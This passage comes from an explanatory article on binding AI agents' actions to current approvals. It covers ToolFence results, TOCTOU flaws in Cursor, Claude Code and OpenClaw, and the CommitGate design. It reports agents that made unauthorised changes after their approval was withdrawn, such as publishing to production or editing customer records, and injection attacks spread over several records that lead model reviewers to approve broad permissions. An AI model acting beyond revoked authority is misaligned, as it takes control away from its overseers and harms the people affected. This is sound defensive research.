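| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| No check of argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| No new grants during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |
| No reuse of approvals from earlier sessions | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8 |
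| A model reviews every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |

Checking the argument values prevented most of the attacks. The new grants let the agent complete more tasks. Without them, it completed fewer than it did with no defence (40.1%). This supports the first section's point that an operator can't list every permission in advance.

A separate test used 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. Checking only the tool's name let through 89% of the unauthorised calls. Adding checks on the source of the values, the stage and the number of uses reduced this to under 2%, and ToolFence didn't refuse any legitimate call. But the size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers built the test, because they added wrong-stage and repeated calls, which the stage and use-count checks are designed to stop.

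The main experiments used standard attack templates and fixed attacks from existing benchmarks. An attacker who knew how ToolFence worked might succeed more often. The four models are also well behind the best current ones, which may resist more attacks without ToolFence and leave it less to prevent.

### The gap between approval and effect

ToolFence checks a call just before the tool runs, but circumstances can still change before the action takes lasting effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this gap. For example, an agent may read an approval, prepare a request and send it several minutes later, after somebody has withdrawn the approval or changed the thing it was for. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

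Santos-Grueiro found 17 patched security flaws in the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw that let an agent do something its approval didn't cover. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, after a user approved `sh ./script.sh`, OpenClaw would run the script even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval never matched the action. One of Cursor's dialogs, for instance, showed a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

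### What commit-time authorization requires

Under commit-time authorization, a service makes a lasting change only if at least one complete justification for that exact change is current at that moment. Suppose the on-call engineer approves one restart of the checkout service. The approval expires at 3:10 a.m. and applies only if the health check is failing and the agent has saved the logs.

| Part of the justification | What the service checks | For the maintenance agent |
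|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names this change | The engineer's approval, until 3:10 |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The health check is still failing |
| Dependencies | The required earlier steps have finished | The agent has saved the logs |
| Binding | The request matches the approved change | One restart of the checkout service |
| Eligibility | This run of the task may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run |

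Some changes need only the grant and the binding. Whatever parts a policy requires, they must all belong to the same justification:

```
authorized = there is one justification J
             such that every required part of J is valid now
```

A program must check all parts of an approval together. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, a second approval covers version 8, and the owner then withdraws the second approval. A program that checks each part separately could find a live grant in the first approval and the current version number in the second, although no live approval covers the current version.

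### A restart that is no longer approved

Suppose the maintenance agent reads the engineer's approval at 3:01, saves the logs and sends the restart request at 3:05. The platform that hosts the service also stores the approvals and health checks.

| What happens in between | If the agent checks only at 3:01 | With commit-time authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restart | Restart |
| The service recovers at 3:03 | Restart, which interrupts customers | Refusal |
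| The engineer withdraws the approval at 3:04 | Restart | Refusal |
| Saving the logs takes until 3:12 | Restart under an expired approval | Refusal |
| The engineer withdraws the approval, but a colleague has separately approved the same restart | Restart | Restart under the colleague's approval |

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, collects signed statements about each part from the systems responsible for it and searches them for one complete justification. The platform then repeats the necessary checks in the same indivisible step as the restart, so nothing can change between the checks and the restart.

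This is harder when a different service stores the approvals, because the platform can't keep that service's records from changing while it acts. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change, and the platform uses it up in the same step as it makes the change.

The drawback is that withdrawing the approval no longer takes effect immediately. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With a one-second reservation and accurate clocks, the restart could still happen about a second after the engineer withdraws the approval.

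Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that every change in a model of the system has a valid justification when it takes effect. The proof assumes that all changes go through the protected service, and it doesn't help if the operator's policy leaves out a relevant fact. For example, if the policy doesn't mention the health check, the platform will restart a healthy service.

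### What agents did when an approval changed

Santos-Grueiro tested how five models respond when authority changes partway through a task. The prompt told each agent to modify something only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. The 18 synthetic tasks required writing to services on a local machine. In some runs the agent received no signal that its authority had changed, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the approval's status.

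The table counts the runs, out of 36, in which an agent completed its task by making an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Anthropic's API refused some of Fable's requests, so its row leaves out those runs.

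Notices helped much more than the status tool, because only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the tool after the change. More than half of the changes were impossible for the agent to discover without a signal, so these figures don't mean that the models knowingly ignored the rule.

No unauthorised change went through when the service checked authority at the moment of the change, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after losing authority is more informative. In 42 of the protected runs for each model, the agent still had a legitimate way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

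In another test, agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and published the result. Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval for publishing to production without telling the agents. When the release service checked only that the code repository hadn't changed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. With the full check, they never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separately approved staging area, as instructed. The code passed its tests either way, so the tests couldn't have detected the missing approval.

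Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem too. In all 12 unprotected runs of three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark, four of the models changed customer records after losing approval. The official scorer gave every run full credit.

Most of Santos-Grueiro's experiments used working databases, code repositories and agent software, which makes them more realistic than ToolFence's. But he wrote the authorization policies himself and ran everything in isolated environments, so nobody has yet tested the design on a production system.

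CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a sequence of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. That comparison excludes the time needed to enforce the policy in the first place. A service that currently checks nothing would probably slow down by tens of milliseconds per change, which is still far less than the time a person or a model needs to approve a request.

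### Do exact grants multiply requests?

The full ToolFence system needed fewer than one model review per task, even though an agent might be expected to need many more grants when each one is exact. It kept the number of reviews low partly by making the approvals less exact. Once a reviewer has approved a pattern, such as a payment whose amount and recipient both come from the user's request, ToolFence can reuse the decision in later sessions for other amounts and recipients. Without this reuse, the number of reviews doubled.

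In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, stricter binding led to refusals of actions that had been approved. Each approval covered one version of an entire ticket, so even a change to a field the agent hadn't read invalidated it. This caused 16 refusals across the five models. The agents also sometimes sent two approved changes together. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the service refused the second in all five cases.

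The problem gets worse when many agents work on the same thing. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded each time, and the other 15 would have needed new approvals.

An operator can reduce these refusals by tying an approval to only the relevant facts. In a small test, approvals tied this way let all nine harmless cases through, while approvals tied to a service-wide counter blocked all nine. But choosing the relevant facts takes work, and a mistake could let through a change the approver wouldn't have wanted.

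Commit-time authorization also allows standing rules, so people don't have to approve every action. The approval service must still turn the rule into an exact grant for each action. But the agent can do anything the rule covers, so a rule as broad as `python:*` would remain dangerous.

Exact grants therefore suit rare actions with serious consequences. The maintenance agent's 12 restarts a month would need only 12 grants. A sandbox is more practical for a coding agent that edits hundreds of files a day.

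### When the reviewer approves the wrong action

Santos-Grueiro's guarantee covers only whether an action matches a current approval, not whether the approval was sensible. If the engineer mistakenly approves restarting the payment service, commit-time authorization lets the agent restart that service and do nothing else.

ToolFence relies on a model to review new grants, and model reviewers make mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from AgentLAB, where between 20% and 38% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the agent's model. These attacks spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful step comes to look necessary for the task. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer may then approve overly broad permissions.

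The reviewer's decisions don't cause every failure, though. On ASB, removing new grants lowered the attack success rate only from 5.1% to 4.8%, so most of the successful attacks must have worked without a new grant.

The user can also make the mistake. In the test with 285 unauthorised calls, five passed every check. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Checking where a value came from can't detect this, because the value did come from the user.

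An exact grant still limits the damage from a bad approval, usually to one action. That is much better than a token that works for an hour, but it won't help if that action is an irreversible payment.

### Comparable checks in released software

Some released software already ties approvals to individual actions. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes approvals in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. An approval normally covers one tool call, which the software identifies by an ID. A developer can also let the approval cover every later call to the same tool during that run. According to Santos-Grueiro, a recent version of the toolkit also matches the approval to a fingerprint of the call's arguments.

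This ensures that the agent runs the call the person approved, but not that the reasons for approving it still hold. A long time can pass between the approval and the call, because OpenAI lets developers save a paused run in a database and resume it later.

Other products differ in what they check before running an approved action. Since fixing the flaws described earlier, OpenClaw has tied approvals to a command's arguments, folder and environment, and it checks that an approved script hasn't changed. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when the program opens the file. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands coding agent run an approved call without checking whether the approval or the circumstances have changed.

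Microsoft has specified a design closer to the full one in ADR 0030, a design record it accepted in September 2026 for its agent governance toolkit. Under this design, each approval covers one action and works only once. The software checks the approval and uses it up in a single step. The application still has to check any facts outside the approval, such as whether the service is still down. Santos-Grueiro doesn't identify a deployed product that checks all five parts of a justification.
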